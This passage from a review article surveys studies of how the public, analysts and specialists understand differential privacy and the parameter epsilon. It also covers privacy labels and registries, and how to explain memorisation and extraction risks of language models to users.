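| What the protection costs in accuracy | 27.3% | 14.0% | 48.8% |

The jump from 19% to 87% is the largest effect in any of these studies, but the consequence description practically answers that question. The second row is more informative, because most people who had read that a thief could find real records in the company's database did not conclude that an employee with access to it could too. People learned what the text stated but seldom inferred the rest, so an explanation has to name every consequence that matters, even when one follows from another.

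Most people didn't realise they were having difficulty. In a separate experiment, only 13% rated the description they had read as hard to understand. Those who did mostly highlighted "noise" and "random", which are also the words experts use first.

Stating the consequence also corrected a mistaken preference. When people read definitions, 54.0% were willing to let the app use their data on its server under central protection and 49.7% under local protection, although local protection is stronger. When the descriptions stated what would happen if someone broke into the company's database, the figures were 52.6% for central protection and 58.7% for local.

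Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, built on this with labels modelled on the nutrition tables on food. Each row lists one way a medical record could get out, such as a hack, a court order or a published chart, and whether the protection prevents it. The researchers interviewed people about early versions of labels, diagrams and metaphors, then tested refined labels and metaphors in a survey of 698 people. The labels were a promising way to give people accurate expectations, while explaining only the process was not enough. Adding a short account of how the method works to the statement of consequences increased trust.

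These labels assume a small ε. For central differential privacy, the row on published charts reads "False", meaning that charts could not reveal the person's medical history. That is a fair summary at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 2 a plain "False" would be untrue, because the manager in the workplace scenario guesses right 82 times in 100 from a published count. Smart and colleagues suggest that future work could combine their labels with an explanation of ε. The two would complement each other, but none of the studies covered here tested the combination.

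### Protection that people only imagine

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy that the public encounters, from companies, news outlets and academic texts. They found six common themes and wrote or chose one short description for each. One called differential privacy "the gold standard". Another, which focused on risk, said that "individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". None made clear whether the protection was central or local.

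In a first survey, 1,216 people said which possible leaks they would want to understand before sharing their salary or medical records. In a second, 1,208 others read one of the six descriptions or none, and said which leaks they thought could happen. The table combines the two surveys, and its odds ratios compare the "almost no risk" description with no mention of protection.

| Possible leak | Share of people concerned about it | Odds ratio for expecting protection | Does central differential privacy prevent it? |
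|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the data to another organisation | 60.3% | 2.27 | No |
| Access by the organisation collecting it | 55.3% | 1.43 (not significant) | No |
| A hack | 52.1% | 2.58 | No |
| Access by a data analyst | 43.5% | 2.46 | Not usually |
| Published charts | 40.8% | 2.40 | Yes, if ε is small |
| A court order | 39.8% | 1.86 | No |

The description that reassured people most led them to expect five things, all of which would be true under local differential privacy but only one of which is true under central differential privacy. The wording is the same for both, so nobody could judge whether it misleads without knowing where the noise is added. Even the phrase "gold standard", which contains no information about the method, nearly doubled the odds that people expected protection from hackers. Respondents' expectations were right about half the time for central differential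 privacy and less often for local.

Central differential privacy protects against leaks through charts, which were among the leaks that worried people least. Telling people that charts carried no risk did not significantly affect their willingness to share their data, even if they had named charts as a concern. Telling those worried about hackers that there was no risk of a hack nearly tripled the odds that they would share. An honest description of central differential privacy may therefore disappoint people, because the method protects against a leak that few of them had in mind.

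### Does an explanation make people share more?

The experiments had conflicting results. Xiong and colleagues found that people shared more of their sensitive information when they read about differential privacy. In the second survey by Cummings and colleagues, none of the six descriptions had a significant effect. Nanayakkara and colleagues found large effects.

Cummings and colleagues attribute the first disagreement mainly to method. Xiong and colleagues used longer descriptions, asked a check question, and showed the text again to anyone who got it wrong. In the experiments on sharing, they then excluded people who failed the check a second time, as well as some who had rushed or taken part twice. In their first experiment, 465 of the 598 participants remained. Their result applies to people who have read an explanation with some care, while Cummings and colleagues tested people who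 had glanced at a sentence or two.

The results of Nanayakkara and colleagues are compatible with this. The increases they found were for explanations that included ε, and each of those explanations had a somewhat larger advantage over the existing description than over no protection. This implies that people who read the existing description were, if anything, slightly less willing to share than people with no protection. The researchers report no test of that difference, so it may be chance, but it gives no sign that a general description without ε persuades anyone. Merely announcing a privacy technique mostly did not affect decisions, though details of the risk did.

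The interviews in *Exploring User-Suitable Metaphors for Differentially Private Data Analyses* (Karegar, Alaqra and Fischer-Hübner, 2022) are a partial exception, because several participants considered the existence of some protection technique reason enough to share data. Those participants were answering for a fictional person, with a friendly interviewer and plenty of time, so they may have been more trusting than someone reading a consent form.

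### Blurred faces and spinning wheels

Karegar and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Europe, none with a background in computing or engineering, about metaphors for differential privacy. All the scenarios involved a health app that estimates stress from selfies. For local protection, participants saw an increasingly pixelated photograph, and a wheel that the app spins to decide whether to report a person's true answer or a random one. For central protection, they saw a pixelated picture combining many users' faces. A fourth metaphor showed a trained machine-learning model as a brain with some connections greyed out.

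Most participants understood from the pictures that distortion protects privacy and costs accuracy. But they also took away ideas that are wrong:

- The pixelated photographs suggested that someone could undo the protection. One participant called it "very easy to reverse". In fact, nobody can subtract random noise without knowing what it was.
- Some took the pixelation for a form of encryption, and others thought the system picked out the sensitive details and hid only those.
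- With the combined picture, some believed that mixing everyone's data together was protection enough. One considered the picture safe because it was "not linked to any specific person".

The last idea comes close to a belief in complete anonymity. Many participants correctly said that an attacker with outside knowledge would gain little, but they attributed this to the mixing rather than the noise. In the workplace scenario, mixing alone would not protect the employee, because a manager who knows everyone else's answers can work out the last one from an exact total, however large the team. Participants mostly saw the need for noise once the interviewer asked about someone with an unusual feature that would still be visible in the combined picture.

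The wheel did not make people think the process was reversible. It was also better at conveying deniability, since an outsider can't tell whether a given answer was true or random. But participants found it harder to follow than the photograph, and some struggled to apply either metaphor to other kinds of data. When asked how distortion would work on numbers, several imagined blurred digits. The brain, the study's only metaphor for a trained model, caused the most confusion, and some people took it for an image of a user's own brain.

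A metaphor can also change how much protection people ask for. Preferences ranged from no noise to a lot of it with the photograph, but with the wheel all ten participants chose the version less likely to reveal the true answer. Participants in an earlier study by Bullek and colleagues (2017), described by Xiong and colleagues, could correctly rank three wheels by how private they were. For a sensitive question, 75% chose the most protective wheel, but 20% chose the least protective, often because a random answer felt like lying. None of these metaphors would let someone judge whether an ε of 2 is enough.

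### Who took part, and in what

| Study | Participants | Situation | ε behind the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 2,858 US crowd workers recruited for the main experiments | Health app | Not stated |
| Cummings and colleagues | 2,424 US crowd workers | Salary survey or medical research | Not stated |
| Franzen and colleagues (2022) | 343 US crowd workers | Ride-sharing app | 0.1 |
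| Karegar and colleagues | 30 interviewees in Europe | Health app | Levels of distortion only |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | 963 US adults from an online panel | Review of a manager | 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 4 |
| Smart and colleagues | 698 survey respondents | Medical research | Assumed to be small |

Only two of these studies gave people a number that came from ε, and only one varied it. The online samples tend to be younger and better educated than the population, and the interviewees in Europe were mostly under 26 and in higher education. Comprehension could well be lower, then, among older people or those who rarely use the internet.

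All the situations were imaginary. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that more than three quarters of their respondents were concerned about the fictional manager, so the respondents probably took the task seriously. But people who are paid to read a scenario and must pass a check question to continue will read it more closely than most users read a privacy notice.

The best-tested explanation also covers only the simplest possible release, a single count of yes-or-no answers that each person can change by exactly 1. The only harm considered was that the manager would guess one yes-or-no fact, starting from even odds. Nanayakkara and colleagues expect their method to extend to other statistics, but warn that more complex algorithms may be harder to explain. They tested nothing above ε = 4, where 93 out of 100 reports already lead the manager to the employee's true answer. Their scenario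 also has no δ, and each person has only one record.

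## What analysts and specialists do with epsilon

A regulator judging a privacy guarantee has more time than someone reading a consent form, and usually some technical help, but must decide whether a particular ε is good enough. Data owners face nearly the same decision when they set ε for a release. Researchers have studied data owners mostly by watching them use software, and in much smaller numbers than the public.

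### Following the recommended value

Murtagh, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Usable Differential Privacy*, tested PSI, a tool for publishing statistics from a sensitive dataset without writing code. The 20 participants in the main study all had experience of data analysis, but only three called themselves familiar or very familiar with differential privacy. They read an introduction, which took about four and a half minutes on average, and received a toy dataset of 1,000 Californians. Their first job was to choose ε and δ. The introduction recommended three settings:

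| If the data became public | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| No material harm, but the data is confidential | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Risk of material harm | 0.25 | 1 in a million |
| Serious harm likely | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |

Nineteen of the 20 participants entered suitable values. Sixteen copied a row exactly, and three picked other numbers within the recommended ranges. The last one swapped the two parameters, entering an ε of one in a million and a δ of 0.25. A δ that large would allow a procedure to publish the whole dataset one time in four.

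The success rate is weak evidence of understanding, because a choice counted as appropriate if it followed the tool's recommendations, which doesn't require knowing what ε means. In a more informative later task, the researchers told participants that the data was more sensitive than they had thought and asked them to make the necessary changes. Four of the 20 failed. They tried changing the confidence level, which only affects how the tool states its error margins, or the error allowed for a single statistic, which moves ε from one statistic to another without changing the total. The 16 who succeeded may just have moved down a row in the tool's recommendations, without understanding ε.

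Murtagh and colleagues conclude that people can work with differential privacy without fully understanding it, provided that the tool guides them well. Eleven of their participants voiced confusion about the privacy "budget", the total ε that all the statistics share, but still completed an average of 8.9 of the 11 tasks.

That is reasonable for a data owner, but it leaves the decision to whoever wrote the recommendations. *Don't Look at the Data!* (Sarathy, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that PSI's successor, DP Creator, sets ε to 1 for data that could cause a risk of material harm. PSI recommended 0.25 for data with the same description. The change raised the largest ratio from 1.3 to 2.7, and most users would presumably have accepted either value. A regulator can't rely on a default, because the regulator has to judge whether the developer chose a suitable value.

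Expertise does not reliably prevent mistakes. *SoK*, by Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, reviews 27 studies of how people use and understand differential privacy. In one of them, experienced practitioners who wrote their own differentially private code often produced insecure programs but felt confident about them.

### Seeing the accuracy and seeing the risk

PSI reported the expected error in each statistic as a number. *Visualizing Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in Differentially Private Data Releases* (Nanayakkara, Bater and colleagues, 2022) presents ViP, a tool that charts the results the noise could produce and redraws them as the user changes ε. One chart uses 20 dots, each standing for a 1 in 20 chance, so a single dot below −4 means that the noise falls below −4 about 1 time in 20. An animation shows one random result after another, much like the sample reports that misled laypeople,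 but it doesn't stop at ten results.

The designers meant ViP for clinical researchers and tested it with 16 research practitioners who had little or no background in differential privacy. Each participant completed tasks with ViP and with a control. With ViP, they were better at judging where a noisy result would probably fall and at comparing confidence intervals with and without the privacy noise. Both gains concern accuracy, which matters to an analyst but is not what a privacy regulator mainly needs to judge.

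ViP also displays disclosure risk, using a formula from earlier research. The formula assumes an attacker who knows all n records in a dataset, knows that the calculation left one out, and tries to work out which. For a count, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success is the reconstruction bound for swapped records, with δ left out and a baseline of 1 in n. At ε = 2, the limit is 45 in 100 for a dataset of 10 people and 7.3 in 1,000 for a dataset of 1,000. The same ε therefore looks much safer in a large dataset, but only if the attacker has no other way to narrow down the possibilities.

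Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, tried showing how risk varies between the people in a dataset. Their indicator gives each person a score based on how much the result would change without that person's record and how much noise is added. For a simple count, the score is 1 + 1/ε for someone who is counted and 1/ε for someone who isn't. At ε = 0.5, the scores are fairly close, at 3 and 2. At ε = 5, they are 1.2 and 0.2, so the people who were counted stand out. The indicator is purely relative, so similar scores don't mean everyone's risk is low.

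To test it, the researchers recruited online 100 people with degrees and a background in computing or mathematics. The 56 who passed a quiz on a short tutorial then chose an ε between 0.5 and 5 for each of two queries about a sample of census-type records. One query counted people under 40 with incomes above $50,000, and the other counted people with advanced degrees and lower incomes, separately for each race. Participants were told to protect the people in the data while keeping the answers as accurate as possible. Everyone saw the range of results that each ε could produce, and 27 participants chosen at random also saw a plot of the range of risk scores, from the least to the most exposed person.

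Nineteen of those 27 chose an ε of 1.5 or 2 for both queries. The choices of the 29 people without the plot varied much more, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Prior knowledge of differential privacy had no obvious effect.

Zhu and Castro Fernandez treat this agreement as evidence that the plot helped. The plot did affect people's choices, but the task had no correct answer, and a misleading picture could also lead everyone to the same value. The participants were also not responsible for real data, so nobody had to defend their choice.

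The researchers then recruited another group, of whom 20 passed the quiz, and showed them histograms of the same scores. A histogram contains more information than a range, but eight of these participants chose an ε of 3.5, 4 or 4.5 for the second query. The researchers suggest that participants may have decided that protecting the majority was enough, because the histograms showed most people with small, similar scores and only a few with large ones. Some may also have found the histograms hard to read. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not ask participants about their choices. This group was also recruited separately, which makes the comparison weaker than the first one.

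If the first explanation is right, the participants saw the distribution and knowingly accepted a higher risk for a few people, a choice that the range plot had discouraged by drawing attention to the extremes. Developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to report an average extraction rate or the rate for the most exposed texts.

An ε chosen by looking at the risk scores depends on the data, so publishing it can reveal something about the people in the dataset. Zhu and Castro Fernandez offer a version of their method that makes the choice differentially private, but this uses some extra ε.

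### Fear of choosing wrongly

Sarathy and colleagues watched 19 people use DP Creator and asked them to think aloud. Nine were academic researchers and ten managed data archives. All had worked with sensitive data, but none had used differential privacy. The team recruited participants through organisations in contact with OpenDP, the project that develops the tool, so the participants were probably more sympathetic to it than most.

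Participants understood that giving a statistic a larger share of the privacy budget makes it more accurate, but many didn't know why the tool asked for other settings. One considered income more sensitive than age, and entered a wider range of possible incomes to hide the true values better. A wider range adds noise because one person could then change the result by more, but ε stays the same, so the data is no better protected. The participant had drawn a sensible conclusion from "more noise means more privacy", which most explanations state in some form.

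Participants disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A social scientist felt uncomfortable seeing ε and δ, and another participant said, "I would go with the default values anyways". People with more training in statistics asked for a fuller account of the method, because they didn't feel confident enough to use the tool on real data without one. One analyst read that the counts in a chart could be off by about 300 but couldn't tell whether that was a lot, because the tool didn't say how many people were in the dataset. Similarly, readers given an extraction rate without a baseline can't tell whether it is high.

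Most participants trusted the algorithms but doubted their own choices. Data owners worried about being liable if a wrong setting exposed someone, and one thought that untrained researchers would avoid the tool for fear of damaging their careers. An archivist wanted a lawyer to check that the archive would not be responsible for what researchers did with it. Sarathy and colleagues recommend that trained administrators govern the privacy parameters and that users be able to consult specialists.

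### What specialists want on a label

Specialists also disagree about what counts as a good ε, though they agree on much of what a developer should disclose. For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists from 10 organisations in 2024 about a standard label for differential privacy. Five had played key roles in releases by the US government and six in releases by companies.

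All 12 wanted the label to state the privacy parameters. Eight stressed ε, and eight stressed the privacy unit, which seven said people often overlook. One thought that having to name the unit would expose companies that advertise protection for each user but provide it only for each device. Another said the unit is harder to explain when a developer trains a model with noise.

The researchers also asked who needs to see each item. Many specialists gave no opinion on some items, so the smaller counts show little more than individual views:

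| Item on the label | Important for the public (yes / no) | Important for technical users (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 8 / 2 | 9 / 1 |
| Privacy unit | 6 / 2 | 7 / 0 |
| Who handles the raw data | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Results of simulated attacks | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Accuracy of the results | 2 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Delta | 1 / 2 | 3 / 0 |
| Method of adding noise | 0 / 4 | 4 / 0 |
| Settings such as the clipping limit | 0 / 4 | 4 / 0 |
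| Limits on an attacker's error rates | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

The specialist who raised the last item singled out policymakers as an audience for it. An attacker trying to tell whose records are in a dataset can wrongly name people who are absent or miss people who are present. Differential privacy prevents both errors from being rare at once. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, an attacker who wrongly names 5 in 100 absent people can correctly name at most 37 in 100 of those present.

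Simulated attacks are the closest item to an extraction rate. Two specialists thought everyone would benefit from seeing the results, because an attack on real data is easier to grasp than an abstract guarantee. One of them also warned of privacy theatre. If ε is so large that the guarantee is nearly worthless, a developer needs attack results to show that the noise achieved anything, and those results often describe the average case and understate the worst case.

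Even specialists can misread a guarantee if the privacy unit is unclear. Dibia and colleagues cite a release of location data that accompanied a 2019 article on how people move around cities. A confusing statement of the unit led three researchers to believe that the guarantee was weaker than claimed, and they published a critique in 2022. The original team had to clarify the guarantee in a published reply, and the vague wording harmed their reputation.

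However, the specialists disagreed about which values of ε are normal, with suggestions ranging from 0.001 to 20. Five considered values of 4 or below common or ideal, while two found values up to 10 reasonable. An ε of 3 would therefore satisfy the first five. One of the others would call it medium privacy, and another would consider it too high for simple data but acceptable for complex data.

Their suggestions for δ differed even more. For a dataset of a million people (n = 1,000,000), one specialist's rule of 1/√n gives a δ of 1 in 1,000, while another's rule of 1/(n × log n) gives about 7 in 100 million. The first rule would allow about 1,000 people's data to be fully exposed, even with ε = 0.

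Specialists agreed more on the unit of protection, with four favouring a user or an individual. Most of the 12 would accept VaultGemma's ε of 2, but it applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to the user or individual those four favoured.

This makes some of the proposed designs hard to carry out. Four specialists wanted ε shown as a range or grade, and one compared this to the letters on appliance energy labels. Somebody would first have to decide where each grade begins, and these interviews provide no basis for that. The specialists also warned that readers are too quick to compare bare numbers, including ones that aren't comparable.

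The researchers proposed a two-layer label, with a plain summary on top and technical details underneath. Everyone supported the layers, although no one had suggested them unprompted. Most of those who discussed placement put the privacy unit and ε in the top layer, and the method and its settings in the second. Two wanted a third layer in between, and one explained that a demographer differs greatly from a member of the public. That middle layer would probably suit many regulators. Two specialists suggested adding the label to AI developers' model cards.

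Dibia and colleagues include a first design but have not yet tested it with users. They report that the main point of agreement about the general public was that nobody knows how best to explain these parameters to them.

### A public registry of epsilon values

One way to find out what is normal is to collect the choices organisations have made. In 2019, Nitin Kohli, Deirdre Mulligan and Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, proposed an "Epsilon Registry" where organisations would publish their ε and other technical choices, with their reasons, so that others could learn from these choices and hold the organisations to account.

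Parts of this now exist. Damien Desfontaines has kept an informal list of real-world uses since 2021. The company Oblivious began a more systematic registry with OpenDP in 2024. It launched a prototype in September 2025, with a proposal that NIST host it. Much of the prototype's design comes from *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025). The paper's own version contains 21 uses of differential privacy, taken from public documents. Another survey had found at least 42 in papers and blog posts.

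Each entry follows a standard card with three levels of detail:

- Tier 1 requires only basic facts, such as the organisation, the purpose and the year. It does not require ε.
- Tier 2 adds the privacy unit, the parameters, the version of differential privacy and who handles the raw data.
- Tier 3 adds an exact definition of which datasets the guarantee compares, the reasons for trusting each party, and how privacy loss adds up over several releases.

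The tiers make the registry easier to join, but a regulator should check which tier an entry belongs to, since a company with a Tier 1 entry could truthfully say that its product is in the registry without disclosing anything about how strong the protection is. The exact definition of the compared datasets also matters more than its place in Tier 3 suggests, because the upper limit on an attacker's success depends on it.

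Nanayakkara and colleagues tested their version with 16 practitioners, who were enthusiastic and examined past uses carefully, including how open each organisation had been. When asked to plan a new release, they based their choices on similar entries but differed on what made an entry similar. This resembles how the PSI participants used the recommended settings. It is more thoughtful but has the same weakness, because a registry records the values organisations chose, not whether those values were adequate. If most early entries have a large ε, later users may take that as permission to choose one too.

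The practitioners thought a registry could help them explain differential privacy to their legal teams. They also expected organisations to hesitate, because entries take work, public choices attract criticism, and someone has to check the quality of submissions.

### Regulators and lawyers

No study in the review by Dibia and colleagues tested how regulators or lawyers understand ε. The review sorts participants into end users, technical users, and technical users who already know differential privacy, with no category for people who enforce or interpret the law. Its search was done in July 2024 and may have missed some studies, but researchers who later ran interviews about a label still called for research with legal and regulatory experts. The closest groups studied are the archive managers who used DP Creator and the specialists who had worked on government releases, but neither group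 had the job of judging another organisation's claim.

Legal scholars have written a good deal about whether differential privacy meets legal tests, but this work doesn't show whether regulators will read a guarantee correctly. The review describes how Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim formally defined the concept of "singling out" in European data protection law and proved that differential privacy protects against it. Another analysis found gaps between the same law's standard for anonymous data and central differential privacy.

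Dibia and colleagues infer from this legal literature that lawyers may need much the same information as specialists. That is plausible for the contents of a label, since a lawyer also has to know the privacy unit and who holds the raw data. Researchers could fairly easily test whether a lawyer who reads "ε = 2 per sequence" would realise that one person's data can fill many sequences, using the kind of true-or-false questions they have already put to the public.

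## Writing the explanation for users

No published experiment appears to have shown laypeople a memorisation figure and checked what they understood, so the verdicts below are inferred from the experiments on ε. A format that helped there by making a risk easier to read should also help with memorisation, but one that relied on the features of a single noisy count may not.

| Finding about ε | With a formal guarantee for a model | With an extraction rate |
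|---|---|---|
| Give frequencies with one denominator | Transfers, with a larger denominator | Transfers, because the rate is already a count |
| Add an icon array | Transfers unless the chances are tiny | Transfers unless the rate is tiny |
| State consequences before the method | Transfers | Transfers |
| Name what is not protected | Transfers, with a different list | Transfers |
| Compare "if you share" with "if you do not" | Works for someone who has a choice | Compare seen with unseen texts instead |
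| Show sample outputs | Likely to fail | Likely to fail |
| Use a blurring metaphor | Likely to fail | Likely to fail, as there may be no noise to describe |

### Two frequencies and a picture

Nanayakkara and colleagues showed people two frequencies, which can be compared without knowing about differential privacy. This format should carry over to memorisation guarantees, but it needs a larger denominator. At ε = 2, a secret that would appear 1 time in a million without the record can appear at most 7.4 times in a million with it. Out of 100, those chances are 0.0001 and 0.00074, which are hard to picture. "1 out of a million" and "at most 8 out of a million" are easier to compare, with 7.4 rounded up so that the stated limit still holds. It is uncertain whether people judge such small chances well, since the smallest frequency in the workplace experiment was 7 out of 100.

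Icon arrays suit extraction rates in one respect, because each symbol can stand for a passage that somebody tested. In the experiment, each symbol stood for a report that the manager would probably never receive. The writer has to explain in the caption that the symbols are tested passages, or readers may take a coloured one for a person or a conversation. At very low rates, such as 1 in 10,000, a grid of 1,000 symbols would have none coloured, which would suggest that nothing leaks. It is better to leave the picture out then.

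Extraction rates also tend to be reported without a baseline, which makes them as hard to judge as the ride-sharing study's "at most 52%". A matched comparison can provide one. For OLMo 2 32B, the extraction rate is 74 out of 10,000 for Wikipedia passages from the training data and 4 out of 10,000 for unseen ones.

### Consequences before method

The best evidence for leading with consequences comes from the survey by Smart and colleagues, which asked five true-or-false questions about who could see a person's medical record. People who read a label listing the possible leaks got about one more question right than people who read the best earlier text. A metaphor about data wearing a "disguise" made no significant difference. Combining the metaphor with a description of the method made people feel they understood better, but their answers didn't improve significantly.

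The researchers acknowledge that the labels listed exactly what the questions asked about. That weakens the result as a test of explanation in general, but it is still a good reason to tell users directly who can see their data, since they need to know this. Trust was higher with a short account of the method (odds ratio 1.97 against the earlier text), but this difference disappeared when the researchers also added the metaphor, so the effect may not be reliable.

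A label for a chatbot needs different rows from one for medical research. If a company trains a model with differential privacy on its users' chats, the rows might be:

| Who might see what you typed | Does private training limit this? |
|---|---|
| Someone who uses the new model | Yes, but not to zero |
| Someone who steals the new model | Yes, to the same degree |
| Someone who breaks into the stored chats | No |
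| The company's staff | No |
| A court that orders the company to hand over chats | No |

The second row follows from the guarantee, which holds for the model's parameters as well as its answers. The phrase "not to zero" is necessary unless ε is very small.

Smart and colleagues also found design problems in their interviews. Lock symbols reminded people of encryption, where information is either protected or not. Some people read red as danger and others as "blocked". Diagrams did worst. Two of the four people who saw one for central differential privacy said its barrier kept out hackers, although the hackers were drawn on the unprotected side. A diagram of a training pipeline would probably cause similar confusion.

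An explanation of an extraction rate should state what the test left out, such as near-copies or the user's own chats. It shouldn't use the word "protects", because an extraction rate doesn't describe a protection.

### With and without your data

Nanayakkara and colleagues compared sharing with not sharing because people can rarely stop a whole data collection but can often decide whether to share their own record. Users who can choose whether a chatbot trains on their chats face the same decision. Users without that setting can still leave details out of a chat, much as respondents to the compulsory survey could lie.

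The comparison is only fair if the guarantee covers everything the user typed. If the guarantee is per message, "if you share" describes the effect of sharing one message, but the user is deciding whether to share hundreds. The guarantee also covers only one model. The blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by Damien Desfontaines, shows that two releases with the same ε have a combined guarantee of 2ε. If a company trains four models a year on the same chats, each with ε = 2, the total by this rule is 8, and the largest ratio is about 3,000 instead of 7.4. The text should either use the total or say that its numbers are for one model.

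Someone whose web page has already been scraped never chose whether to share it, so the wording "if you share" would be wrong and insulting. The developer could compare the actual model with one trained without the page, to show what a removal request might achieve for later models, but most models trained on web text have no ε to base that comparison on. This person mainly wants to know whether the model can repeat the page, so the most useful thing the developer could do is run an extraction test on that page and report the result.

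### Harmless samples and exact copies

People in the workplace experiment understood sample reports worst of all the formats, and samples should work even less well for explaining memorisation. The noise in that experiment changed every report, so ten reports gave at least some information about it. But if a model leaks a phone number 1 time in 1,000, ten sample answers will show no leak about 99% of the time. Users who test the model themselves have the same problem, because ten attempts without a leak show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance per attempt is below about 26%. Showing users a leak selected as an example makes leaks seem more common than they are, unless the explanation also includes how rare they are.

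Nearly all of a model's answers may contain nothing about a person, and a rare one may contain their words exactly. Blurring metaphors, such as a pixelated photograph, give the wrong idea of a leak because they suggest that everything the model produces about the person will be slightly degraded. The "disguise" metaphor has the same problem.

The spinning wheel in the European interviews showed people that they could deny their answer, since a "yes" might have come from chance. That works for a yes-or-no answer, which chance often produces. But if a model prints someone's nine-digit account number next to their name, nobody will believe it was a coincidence.

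### Out of 100 what?

Chance entered the workplace survey once, when the company drew the noise for the manager's report. A language model involves chance twice. The noise and the random batches in training determine which model comes out, and the finished model then usually picks its words with some randomness each time it answers. The guarantee limits the probability over both together, so a statement such as "1 out of 100" can describe very different situations:

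| Situation | Chance on one attempt | Chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 100 possible models always prints the secret, and the others never do | 1% | 1% |
| Every possible model prints it 1 time in 100 | 1% | 63% |

In the first situation, the released model either is safe or leaks the secret every time, and trying the prompt once would show which. In the second, anyone who repeats the prompt enough times will get the secret.

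The clearest way to explain a formal guarantee is to count possible models and include all of the attacker's attempts on each one. "Out of 100 models that we could have trained, someone who tries 100 times would succeed with at most 8" makes clear what each 100 counts. This wording is valid because the inequality also holds for "the secret appears at least once in 100 attempts", provided that the baseline allows the same 100 attempts. Nanayakkara and colleagues similarly told respondents that there were many potential reports but that the manager would receive only one.

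An extraction rate from the usual test involves no chance from training, which is over, or from generation, because the model always takes the most probable token. "Out of 10,000" is therefore a count of passages. A rate over repeated attempts also has to give the chance of extraction and the number of attempts, as in "30 out of 1,000 passages have at least an even chance of appearing within 100 attempts".

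### Why 82 out of 100 is the wrong number to copy

Participants in the workplace experiment were told that, for ε = 2, 82 out of 100 reports would lead the manager to the employee's true answer. This figure applies only to a single count with Laplace noise, so it cannot be reused for every system with ε = 2.

The general limit follows from e^ε, the largest ratio between a result's probabilities with and without the record. An attacker's odds can grow by at most that factor. At ε = 2, an attacker who starts from even odds can reach 7.4 to 1, a probability of e²/(1 + e²), or about 88 out of 100. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the same limit for guessing whether a record was in the training data. Desfontaines calls the results for larger values of ε scary. At ε = 5, an attacker's suspicion can rise from 10% to 94%.

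The figure of 82 is lower because a report with Laplace noise doesn't always raise the manager's belief to the 88% limit. If the employee answered "no", half of the possible reports show a count of 1 or more, and each of those raises it to 88%. The other reports are less informative or make the wrong answer look more likely, so overall the manager guesses right 82 times in 100.

A trained model usually stays far below the limit set by ε. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single number, μ, almost exactly describes the privacy guarantee of most realistic training runs that add noise. An ε of 2 with a δ of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a μ of about 0.5. Someone who starts from even odds and guesses whether a record was in the training data would then be right at most 60 times in 100, rather than the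 88 calculated from ε alone.

This happens because the ratio in such a run is rarely close to 7.4. A formula from Kifer and colleagues for this kind of noise gives a typical ratio of about 1.13 when μ is 0.5. The ratio exceeds 7.4 in about 9 out of 100,000 runs. That rate is roughly nine times δ, which illustrates their warning that δ is not the probability that the ε bound fails. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) treats δ as that probability when it applies the limit of 88 to trained models "with probability 1 − δ". The error matters little in practice, because an exact calculation of the attacker's average success also gives 88 for any tiny δ.

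For someone guessing a private fact, the difference depends on how easy the fact is to guess:

| Right guesses without the record | Ceiling from ε = 2 and δ = 1 in 100,000 | Ceiling from μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.5 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.4 in 100 | 3.4 in 100 |
| 10 in 100 | 74 in 100 | 22 in 100 |
| 50 in 100 | 93 in 100 | 69 in 100 |

Only a developer who has run the calculation, which takes seconds with existing software, can use the right-hand column. A writer who has only a published ε and δ should use the middle column, because some procedures are much less private than others with the same ε and δ. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues say that μ fits well if the noise is at least twice the clipping limit and training lasts at least 400 steps.

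### Memory, training and memorisation

Many chatbots have a "memory" feature, which stores notes about a user and adds them to later prompts. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has nothing to do with memorisation, but the names are almost the same. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some thought it meant further training. One wondered whether the company was re-labelling old chats and putting them into the model, and worried that this had been happening "from the very beginning". Others believed the chatbot forgot everything when they closed the window. Several said they didn't know.

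Eighteen interviews can't show how common each belief is, but other research has found similar misunderstandings. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that most users wrongly assume that what they disclose stays within one chat session. Earlier studies summarised in *Beyond PII* (2025) found people who thought that language models work like search engines and who didn't understand memorisation. Many also misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), participants broadly knew that training uses their data to improve a model, but were unsure of the consequences. The memory switch and the training opt-out both did worse than controls that delete data, which the researchers attribute mainly to poor understanding.

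A reader with these beliefs could take "our model does not memorise your data" to mean that the memory feature is off, or that the company keeps no chats. "Repeat" is a safer word than "memorise" or "remember", as in "the model could repeat something you typed". The text should also name the memory feature and say that it is separate. Another sentence should explain that deleting a chat does not change a model that has already trained on it, because someone who thinks of the model as a search engine will expect the answer to disappear along with the source.

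### What the protection costs

Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest giving odds for accuracy as well as privacy, because some respondents in the workplace experiment wanted their complaint to count. If the company would send the manager on a training course after a certain number of "no" answers, it could say how likely the noisy count is to reach that number.

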